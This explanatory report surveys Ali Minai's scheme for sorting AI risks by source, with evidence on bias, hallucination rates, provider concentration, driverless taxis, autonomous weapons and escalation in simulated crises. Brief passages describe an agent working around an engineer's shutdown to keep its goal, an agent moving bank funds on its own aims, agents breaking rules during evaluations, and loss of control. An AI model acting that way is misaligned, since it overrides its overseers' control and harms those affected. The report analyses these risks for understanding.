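# Sorting AI risks by source: model, application, malicious-use and psychological risks

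## The five classes and what it means to sort a risk by its source

Artificial intelligence (AI) includes computer programs that score loan applications, large language models, which generate text from patterns in huge collections of writing, and AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up many lists of what can go wrong with such systems, such as invented facts, unfair decisions, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, and machines that escape human control. A classification of AI risks sorts a list like this into groups, usually in the hope that the risks in each group will need similar treatment. It can sort them by kind of damage, severity, industry or source.

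In the essay "The Hazards of AI: Operational Risks", Ali Minai, a computer engineer at the University of Cincinnati who studies neural networks and complex systems, sorts AI risks into five classes by their source. He complains that most discussions of AI risk are ad hoc and lump together risks from different sources. He argues that each class needs its own measures, meaning steps people take to make a risk less likely or less harmful, which many writers call "mitigation".

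The essay cites a preprint of October 2023, so Minai finished it in that month or later. By then, public argument about AI had turned towards catastrophe. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a short consensus paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, warned of widespread harm to society, of people using AI maliciously, and of autonomous systems permanently escaping human control. This list mixes a kind of damage (social harm), a kind of conduct (malicious use) and an event (loss of control). The mixture hardly matters in a brief paper about priorities, but it makes the work of prevention harder to divide up, because a single fraud campaign is both a malicious use and a social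 harm.

### Minai's five classes

A *model risk* comes from how people build, train, access and run an AI system, so the class covers much more than training. If a bank's chatbot shows one customer another customer's balance because an engineer set the permissions wrongly, that is a model risk even though nothing is wrong with the language model itself.

An *application risk* is a risk of harm from using an AI system as intended. For example, an employer might buy a program that ranks job applicants, find that it works as the vendor promised, and dismiss the staff who used to hear appeals from rejected candidates. The definition leaves open whose intention counts. A developer may intend a model for drafting letters, while the company that deploys it intends it for deciding insurance claims. Any harm from deciding claims would then come from a use that the company intended but the developer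 did not.

*Malicious-use risks* come from people who use AI for illicit or inappropriate purposes. The word "inappropriate" extends the class beyond crime to conduct that some legal systems permit, such as circulating humiliating fake pictures of a colleague. A *psychological risk* comes from the interaction between AI and the human mind, as when a person trusts a chatbot too much or comes to depend on one. It can arise even when no one has a bad purpose and the system is working properly.

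Minai calls these four classes the *operational risks*, meaning every AI risk that does not come from the nature of AI itself. The fifth class, *essential risks*, comes from AI's nature as an autonomous, adaptive system with goals. Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of keeping a service online, and the agent works around an engineer's attempt to shut it down because a shutdown would defeat the goal. This behaviour arises because the agent pursues a goal and can choose its own means, so better server management would not remove its source. Minai's first part covers the operational risks, and he promised a second on the essential ones.

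The scheme therefore first separates essential risks, which belong to the nature of AI, from all the rest, and then divides the rest into four classes. Misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend, shows how hard the first step can be. Training produced the unintended aim, which suggests a model risk. But the aim is dangerous chiefly because the system can act on it independently and adapt when people get in the way, which suggests an essential risk. Someone who expects better training methods to solve the problem will lean towards the model class, while someone who expects it to return in any sufficiently capable system will lean towards the essential class. Refining the definitions will not settle this disagreement, because it is about AI itself.

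### "Operational risk" in banking

"Operational risk" has another meaning in finance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common rules for banks, defined it in its 2004 accord as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Banks need it because they must hold capital against such losses, separately from the capital they hold against loan defaults and falling markets.

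Bankers had long used "operational" for whatever was neither credit risk nor market risk, and Minai similarly uses it for whatever is not essential. Minai and the Basel Committee also both define operational risk by its causes, but their definitions can classify the same incident differently. They agree when a criminal clones a customer's voice with AI and persuades a call centre to make a transfer. The bank records an operational loss from an external event, and Minai's scheme also classes the case as operational, under malicious use. When a teenager becomes dependent on a companion chatbot, Minai counts this as an operational risk of the psychological kind, but a bank records nothing because it has lost nothing. The two definitions directly conflict when an AI agent inside a bank's treasury pursues a goal of its own and moves money it should not. The bank classes this as an operational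 loss because a system failed, while Minai classes it as an essential risk, outside the operational classes.

American bank supervisors also used the term "model risk" in 2011 guidance, to mean the damage that follows when a bank bases decisions on incorrect or misused model outputs. Minai would not count the misuse of a sound output as a model risk. The rest of this report uses both terms as Minai does.

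### Source, event and harm

Sorting risks by source assumes that a risk has a source distinct from the harm. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard, defines a "risk source" as any element that can give rise to risk, "alone or in combination". An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the outcome of an event for someone's objectives. A full description of a risk states its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood.

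Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, apply the ISO wording to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. They wrote their catalogue so that people drafting safety standards could copy text straight from it, so they define their terms carefully. They define harm as a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They point out that, under these definitions, risk sources come before harms in the causal chain. Other standards call a risk source a "hazard", the word Minai chose for his title.

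A risk statement thus has three links. A developer trains a medical chatbot on an outdated table of drug doses (the source); the chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose (the event); a patient falls ill (the harm). Dividing the statement in this way makes it possible to see where a measure would act. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a wrong dose and that nurses fail to catch one wrong dose in ten. Then one answer in ten thousand leads to a patient receiving the wrong dose:

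1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The hospital can halve that figure by halving either the chatbot's errors or the share of them that nurses miss, but only the first changes the source of the risk. Halving the chatbot's errors halves the figure only if nurses keep checking as before. Reducing this model risk can also create a psychological risk. If nurses stop checking because the chatbot has become more accurate, they miss a larger share of its errors, and part of the gain disappears.

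Gipiškis and colleagues allow for this. Their sources range from the purely technical to what people do or neglect to do, and include weaknesses in the measures for managing risk, some of which can create new risks. One source they list for model development is the difficulty of filtering very large collections of web text. Data gathered on that scale includes inaccurate and toxic material, as well as text that attackers have planted to corrupt the model, and aggressive filtering also removes a good deal of useful data. Another source is missing documentation when organisations share data. If one partner changes the format and the other misreads the columns as a result, the error surfaces much later in a product that neither of them may have built. These development sources all belong to Minai's model class, although planted text also involves malicious use because the attacker acts deliberately.

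The ISO phrase "alone or in combination" matters for that last case. Many harms have several sources, each necessary for the harm to occur, and a scheme that allows one source per risk will misdescribe them. A scheme must also set how far back to trace causes. An outdated dose table may itself result from a deadline, which may have been set in response to a competitor's product launch. ISO 31000 recognises that an event can itself be a source, so the chain of causes has no natural starting point. Gipiškis and colleagues note that some writers reserve "source" for fundamental and structural causes. Minai's classes mostly stop much nearer to the harm, at the system, its use, the user's purpose or the user's mind. This choice is defensible, since a hospital can replace a dose table but can do very little about competition in the software industry. However, it leaves out pressures shared by many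 incidents.

### One harm, three sources

"AI misinformation" appears in almost every list of AI risks. The term describes a harm, or something close to one (people come to believe false things), but not its cause. The table restates one false belief as three risks. The belief is that polling stations close at six in the evening, when they actually close at eight.

| Source | Event | Harm | Class |
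|---|---|---|---|
| Training has left a model prone to give fluent answers where it lacks the fact | A chatbot invents a closing time of six | Voters who asked it and cannot get there by six stay at home | Model risk |
| A campaign wants its opponents' supporters to miss the vote | Campaign workers use AI to write and post thousands of fake notices that give the time as six | Voters who see the notices stay at home | Malicious-use risk |
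| A reader treats a chatbot as an authority on everything | The chatbot correctly reports that polls closed at six in the last local election and warns that hours may differ; the reader takes six as today's time | The reader stays at home | Psychological risk |

Someone who wants to prevent lost votes has reason to distinguish the three rows, though an election official who only counts the losses does not. The developer can train the model to indicate when it lacks the information, or connect it to the election office's own listings. Neither step hinders the campaign, whose workers already know the right time and are lying about it. A platform can remove the campaign's coordinated accounts, and a prosecutor can bring charges where the law allows. Charges would make no sense in the reader's case, where nobody lied and the chatbot's answer was true. It might help there to have the chatbot refer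 questions about voting to the official page instead of answering them, or to teach the public what chatbots are good for.

The reader's case had to be written carefully to keep it separate from the invented closing time. When trusting a chatbot too much harms someone, it is usually because the chatbot was wrong, so the model's error and the person's trust both contribute. The three rows also leave out much of what "AI misinformation" covers. A social media feed that ranks posts by how much reaction they provoke may show the fake notices to far more people while working as its operator intended, and that is an application risk. "AI misinformation" therefore falls into at least four of Minai's classes, which supports his complaint about lists that treat it as one item.

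### Sorting by harm, by sector and by severity

Sorting by source does not suit every purpose. A list of harms is more useful to legislators who want to know what may happen to the people they represent, courts that must compensate an injured person, and statisticians who track injuries over time. A list of sources starts with training data and permissions, so these readers would have to work out the resulting harms themselves. Sorting by sector suits regulators whose powers cover only one industry. A medicines agency can act on a diagnostic tool but not on a credit score, even if both have the same flaw. However, a flaw in a widely used model will then appear on several sectors' lists, and no regulator will be in a position to notice that it is the same flaw.

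Emergency planners sort risks by severity. York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards* describes their usual tool, the risk matrix, in which they rate each hazard by its frequency and consequences and compare the results. The matrix helps a city decide what to spend money on first. It doesn't help the city choose a countermeasure, because a frequent small failure and a rare large attack can receive the same overall rating while having nothing else in common. European Union law uses a rougher indicator of severity. Under its AI Act, as Gipiškis and colleagues report, a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training is presumed to pose systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm to society. The threshold identifies which developers must take extra care but not what they must guard against, which a list of sources can help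 them work out.

The people who choose and carry out measures need to sort risks by source. These are safety engineers, the staff who run a deployed system, platform security teams, and the standards writers who tell the others what to do. Gipiškis and colleagues place the identification of sources near the start of the safety-engineering process, before anyone selects a measure or decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They argue that deciding what is acceptable takes both technical and moral judgement, and that for the purposes of the AI Act a company's safety team should look into what society as a whole finds acceptable rather than decide alone. A team may know where a risk comes from without knowing whether the public would accept it.

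Each sorting principle is useful to someone, so a large organisation will probably want more than one. MIT's AI Risk Repository, a public database, classifies risks by both cause and domain.

### What a good classification should do

Logicians expect a classification to put every item in exactly one class. In risk management, knowing a risk's class should also help someone decide what to do about it.

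Gaps are the most dangerous failure, because a risk with no place on the list may get no attention. Gipiškis and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty in identifying sources. They offer their catalogue as a checklist, reasoning that engineers overlook less when they work through a list than when they rely on memory, but they warn against treating it or anything derived from it as complete. Minai's top-level division leaves no gap, but only because he defines operational risk as everything that is not essential. The division into four has no such guarantee. Structural risks are the obvious candidates for a gap. They arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems where no single one is at fault, as when several developers each shorten their safety tests a little because the others have done so. That example involves neither malicious intent nor a user's psychology.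 One could call the result a model risk, since hurried testing is part of how a system is built, but an engineer assigned that risk cannot make competitors slow down.

Overlaps do less damage, though they waste time and can leave two teams each believing that the other is handling the problem. York University's article starts from a division of AI threats into intentional and unintentional, calls it insufficient, and adds a class for AI that overtakes human control and decision-making. But the article also says this loss of control may be triggered intentionally or unintentionally, so the new class overlaps with the other two. A saboteur who deliberately releases an uncontrollable agent, for example, belongs in both the intentional class and the new one. The word "access" creates a similar overlap in Minai's scheme. If a thief tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customer records, the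 thief's purpose makes it a malicious-use risk, and the badly guarded access makes it a model risk.

A classification can be useful even if its categories overlap. Gipiškis and colleagues say that some items belong in several of their categories. Tests on a model, for example, may take place during development and again after release. They intend their categories to help people search, and a searcher loses nothing by finding an item twice. Overlap matters more for Minai's classes. If each class is to have its own measures, putting a risk in the wrong class means choosing the wrong measure, and a risk that belongs in two classes may need both sets.

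His scheme depends on meeting the practical demand, and one entry in the catalogue already complicates that. Gipiškis and colleagues describe an experimental measure in which a developer trains a model so that modifying it later for malicious ends is too difficult, while ordinary adaptation stays easy. The risk comes from the intent of whoever might misuse the model, but the developer defends against it by changing the model itself before release. Knowing the source of the risk told the developer what to defend against, but not where to build the defence.

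## Model risks: when the source is how the system is built and run

Minai gives five examples of model risks: bias learned from data, the dependence of many applications on one provider, developers' inability to see inside the remote models they build on, false statements by language models, and AI's energy use. All five fit his definition, which extends well beyond training, though he concedes that two are not specific to AI. Because the examples are mixed, model risks may not be the easiest kind to deal with, even though their source and the place to fix them should both lie inside the system.

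Some risks come from the arrangements around a model. If a provider replaced its model with one that never made a mistake, but kept the same contracts and data centres, the false statements and biased decisions would stop. But a bank that relied on the provider would still lose service in an outage, and the data centres would still draw power.

### Biased data

A machine-learning system adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the patterns in its training data, including unwanted ones. If a company's recruiters used to favour men over equally good women, a program trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. Deleting the column that records sex does not prevent this, because the program can infer sex from other entries, such as the name of a women's college. Gaps in the data also cause problems. A skin-cancer classifier trained mostly on pale skin has few examples from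 which to learn what a melanoma looks like on dark skin.

Chatbots are further trained to give acceptable answers, which can hide a bias from simple tests. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) indirectly tested eight such models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They asked the models to pair the names of groups or people with words from a list, and then to decide which of two people should get which role. Stereotyped associations were widespread, even though such models do well when asked about prejudice openly. The models were of GPT-4's generation and the choices were invented, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a hiring tool of 2026 treats a real applicant unfairly.

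Some evidence suggests that bias reaches people outside the laboratory. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe in their models' documentation with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures that held 869 incidents in January 2025. Developers wrote mostly about bias, safety problems and the limits of their models, and these categories accounted for more than half of the recorded harms. Because the database depends on what journalists choose to cover, that share does not measure how often models fail.

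This risk comes from the model and the data behind it. Better sampling removes only part of the risk, because if the recorded decisions were unfair, even a perfectly representative sample of them will be unfair too. Someone has to choose what the system should do instead of repeating them.

### False statements

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible option and picks one. It does this in the same way whether or not its training covered the relevant fact, so it can give a wrong year for an obscure treaty as fluently as it gives 1945 for the end of the Second World War. Minai calls language models "inherently prone" to such errors, which most people in the field call hallucinations.

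The best current measurements come from a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original form: 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer that only an expert would know. The model has no search tool, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

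incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 10 and declines the other 10 has a rate of 50%.

The table gives rounded results per 100 questions. The October figures are based on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the Claude Fable 5.2 figures are based on the firm's current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Numbers the firm did not publish are calculated from its other scores using simple arithmetic.

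| Model | Result from | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess at. Gemini 4 Argon is wrong least often, but it fails to give a full answer to half the questions. Someone who can check every answer may prefer a model like Fable 5.2, while someone who cannot would be safer with Argon.

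Progress has not been steady. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had lowered the rate from 92% to 51%. In October, Artificial Analysis revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Strict comparison between earlier and later rates is therefore difficult, although GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% on the new set, almost the same as before. In November, the rate rose to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and was 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

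These are results on deliberately hard questions without any means of looking things up, and everyday error rates should be much lower. The test is more useful for what it reveals about "inherently prone". Leading language models range from 4% to 59%, which would be odd if the way they generate text fixed how readily they guess. Training evidently matters a great deal. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Kalai and co-authors that blames the usual benchmarks, which give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Take a model with a one-in-four chance of guessing right. On such a benchmark a guess earns 1/4 of a point on average and silence earns nothing, so guessing pays. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the same guess then earns

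1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2

Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If Kalai and co-authors are correct, false statements come partly from the tests on which developers compete, which are outside any single model. The rest of the source is the model itself, because next-token prediction doesn't guarantee true sentences.

### Many applications, one provider

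Suppose ten banks each use an AI service to screen payments, and each service is down 1% of the time. If the banks use ten separate providers whose failures are independent, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they all use the same provider, the chance is one in a hundred. Each bank has the same downtime in both cases, so no bank has much reason to worry about the difference, even though it matters to the payment system as a whole. A faulty update from a shared provider would also reach all ten banks on the day of its release.

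The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reports in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that large technology companies increasingly sell both AI models and the infrastructure for training and running them. According to the report, this gives them a high degree of control over computing power, data storage and access to models. But new companies have released cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and competition among hardware makers has increased. The FSB also found that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently little use so far in critical functions.

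In its press release, the FSB (2025) named criticality, concentration and substitutability as vulnerabilities. In the example of the ten banks, criticality is how much damage follows if payment screening stops, concentration is how many banks depend on the same supplier, and substitutability is how quickly a bank could switch to another. A highly concentrated market may be tolerable if customers can switch suppliers within an hour.

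It is hard to judge how serious these risks are in practice because the authorities have little data. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Definitions also differ. Some firms that modify an outside supplier's model report it as "internally developed", which makes their dependence look smaller than it is. In a broader assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for an indicator that combines data governance, supply-chain security and the governance of open-source AI.

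This risk comes from the structure of the market. Banks faced it with payment networks and cloud computing long before chatbots, so it is presumably one of the two examples Minai considers not specific to AI. It is also close to a structural risk, because it can arise even when every bank has chosen its supplier sensibly.

### Opacity to those who build on a remote model

A company that builds on a remote model sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. It cannot inspect the training data, the parameters or the provider's unpublished tests. If the provider changes the model, the company may only find out when its product starts to behave differently. For example, if an insurer's claims assistant suddenly becomes stricter, the insurer will struggle to find out whether its own instructions or something the provider did caused the change.

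One obstacle lies in the model itself, because nobody, including the provider, can fully explain a large neural network's behaviour from its parameters. Another is that the provider does not share some of the information it has. Minai's example is about builders at a distance, so it mostly concerns this withheld information, which a contract or a law could require the provider to disclose. Some authorities that the FSB consulted thought the lack of transparency in pre-trained models might be hard to assess under rules written for technology in general.

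Downloading an open-weight model removes the remoteness but often leaves the builder badly informed. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the standard documentation pages for AI models, from the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had a risk section with any substance. In a snapshot from October 2022, 17% of cards had a risk section, so the share fell slightly as the platform grew. Hugging Face hosts many copies and experiments that hardly anyone uses, so these figures probably understate how well popular models are documented.

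Builders who choose open weights also give up some capability. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap on its general index between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12.

### Energy use

A model uses electricity for every token it produces, because each token requires arithmetic with a large number of parameters. Developers pay for training once per model, but they pay running costs on every request. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which models write out intermediate steps before answering. This improves their performance on difficult problems but takes more tokens. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting produced about 173,000 tokens per task, which is the length of a long novel.

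Meanwhile, efficiency is improving quickly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same on the index as GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that the firm had tested in September, at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Cost is only a rough guide to electricity use, but computing accounts for a large part of both.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030 and named AI as the most important driver of the growth. Both figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films. The global share understates the strain on particular places, because operators build data centres close together.

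Model design affects how much energy each task uses, but the total depends on how many tasks people run. The same model also does far more harm to the climate on a coal-fired grid than on a hydroelectric one. The climate harm from aluminium smelters depends on their power source too, so energy use is probably the other example that is not specific to AI.

### Are these risks "of limited significance"?

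Minai considers model risks to be "of limited significance" because they will change as the technology advances. He is right about planning, since a safety policy built around the particular mistakes of 2023 chatbots would already be out of date. Figures on false statements support his view. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 49% of questions wrongly. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 12% wrongly on a harder set.

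However, that is the only one of the five risks with good evidence of shrinkage, and the shrinkage is per question. The number of false statements people receive also depends on how many questions they ask. If they asked more than four times as many questions of this kind, they would receive more false answers than before, despite the fall from 49 to 12. Similarly, when the energy per task falls to 15% of its former level, total consumption still rises if the number of tasks grows more than about 6.7-fold (1 ÷ 0.15). Use is growing, and Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more at the start of 2026.

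Energy use has therefore grown, and dependence on a few providers very likely has too, because more organisations now build on their models. The evidence on opacity is mixed. Open-weight models give builders an alternative, but they have fallen further behind and are often poorly documented. Bias shows no clear trend in either direction. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and environmental impacts in their 2025 edition but left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because they found that the older problems had gone away. They kept unreliability, under the heading of malfunctions.

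Model risks can also get worse as systems change. A chatbot's false statement does no damage until somebody believes it, whereas an agent with access to a company's accounts can act on its own error immediately. Qiao and colleagues similarly observe that the risks of frontier systems now emerge in tool use and organisational processes as well as in individual outputs. Agents that break rules during evaluations also raise the question of whether the fault should be classed as a model risk at all.

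Minai's argument applies best to defects in the model itself, because developers replace their models every few months. The systems and infrastructure around the model change much more slowly. A bank may need years to switch suppliers, and a power station built to serve a data centre can run for decades.

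## Application risks: when the system is used as intended and harm still follows

Developers can reduce many model risks by building better models, but people also have a reason to let better models make more decisions. Minai's application risks come from handing decisions to machines, as in his four examples: self-driving vehicles, autonomous munitions, AI that escalates a crisis, and economic dislocation.

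Handing a decision from a person to a machine matters even when the machine decides as well as the person did. A lorry driver can refuse to set out in fog, and if she sets out and crashes, a court can ask her why. A haulage firm that replaces her with software has to decide in advance how much fog is too much for every lorry in its fleet. If the firm gets this wrong, the error will affect every lorry that meets the same conditions.

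Some systems take over less of the decision from people than others. A driverless taxi brakes with nobody at the wheel. A program that advises an army only makes recommendations, though an officer with four minutes to respond may have little choice but to accept them. Economic dislocation fits the mechanism least well, because the machine takes over the work and the small judgements within it, but an employer still decides to cut jobs.

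### Harm from failure and harm from success

Minai's class of application risks includes harms from systems that fail in difficult surroundings and from systems that do their job well. All four of his examples can produce both kinds of harm.

| Example | Harm when the system fails | Harm when the system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle | It misjudges a wet road and hits a cyclist | Taxi drivers lose their livelihoods |
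| Autonomous munition | It mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry | It hits the kind of target it was meant to hit, but no person judged that particular attack |
| Advice in a crisis | It takes a military exercise for an attack | It shows each of two governments how to stay a step ahead of the other, and the crisis speeds up |
| Office automation | It rejects valid insurance claims after the staff who checked them have left | It does junior clerks' work well, so the firm stops hiring them |

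Better technology reduces the harms caused by a system's faults, but it can increase the harms that occur when the system works as intended. Suppose an insurer employs ten junior clerks. A program that reliably does 30% of their work might replace three of them, and one that does 90% might replace nine. Fixing faults in either program would not save any of those jobs.

### Driverless taxis against human drivers

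The evidence is best for driverless taxis, because their operators in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety agency. They must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while most figures for human drivers come from police reports, which omit many minor collisions. A raw comparison would therefore make the taxis look much more dangerous than they are. Comparing crash rates also requires mileage data, and only Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published enough, according to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag.

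The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, went through the operators' written accounts and counted only crashes that would have been reportable to the police. It found 64 in almost 50 million driverless miles. People driving in the same areas and years had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. The rates per million miles are

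64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 and 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06

so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. By city, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little. Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which drivers crashing at the overall human rate would have had about two crashes.

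Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and focuses on more serious crashes. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it also adjusts the injury-crash figures for crashes that people never report. The table lists Waymo's results below those of IIHS.

| Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
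|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it identifies the crashes it counted so that others can check them. IIHS also independently found 81% fewer injury crashes. The figure for serious injuries is based on few events, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

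Part of the reduction in injuries comes from vehicles being empty rather than from good driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crash reports from all operators of automated driving systems (ADS) with a national sample of human crashes. In 52% of the driverless crashes, nobody was inside the vehicle to be hurt. Jang calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Empty vehicles don't explain the reduction in injuries to people outside the car, though. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93.

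These averages can hide the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. Many of those vehicles had a driver and all were older than today's, so the ratios do not apply to a current Waymo taxi. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The two studies examined different aspects of turning, and Jang does not reconcile them.

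A failure at dusk is also where application risk borders on model risk. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles by day and five at dusk, and drives a tenth of its miles at dusk. Its overall rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

If the developer trains the system on more dusk scenes and halves its errors at dusk, the rate falls to 1.15. If the operator instead has the cars drive their dusk miles by day, the rate falls to 1.0. The extra crashes needed both the poor training and the decision to drive at dusk, so both are contributing sources. Calling the crashes a model risk directs attention to the developer, while calling them an application risk directs it to whoever chose the streets and hours. Waymo used the operator's remedy during the years IIHS studied by keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

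### Autonomous weapons

An army cannot choose its operating conditions as a taxi company can, and its enemy will try to make them more difficult. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A soldier might launch a drone over a valley with instructions to strike any vehicle that matches a profile. The drone finds a match an hour later, when nobody is checking whether the crew has surrendered or a school bus has pulled up alongside. The ICRC therefore warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

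The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. It would let armies use the rest within limits on the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses failure, but the ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that never picked the wrong person, because the ICRC also objects to delegating decisions about life and death to machines.

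Supporters of new weapons often argue that greater precision will spare civilians. The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation. That is a reason to doubt the argument, but it doesn't show whether autonomous weapons spare civilians, because those wars were also fought with many other weapons.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead, they asked a group of experts to draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating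 one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a stronger text.

Most participating governments argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Russia's position is much harder to defend if someone has to make these judgements for each attack as it happens than if a commander can make them once, at launch, for everything the weapon may later encounter.

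The delay matters because bans are easier to agree on before armies depend on a weapon. States banned blinding lasers before they were widely used, and the ICRC cites that ban as a precedent. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet in wide use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

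### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also help start a war without controlling any weapons. A government might use a language model to interpret an opponent's moves and draft replies. If each side answers every move with a slightly stronger one, the conflict escalates with each exchange. At one exchange a day, diplomats have ten days to intervene over ten exchanges, but they have only ten minutes if the models draft each reply within a minute and officials approve it without much thought.

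In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

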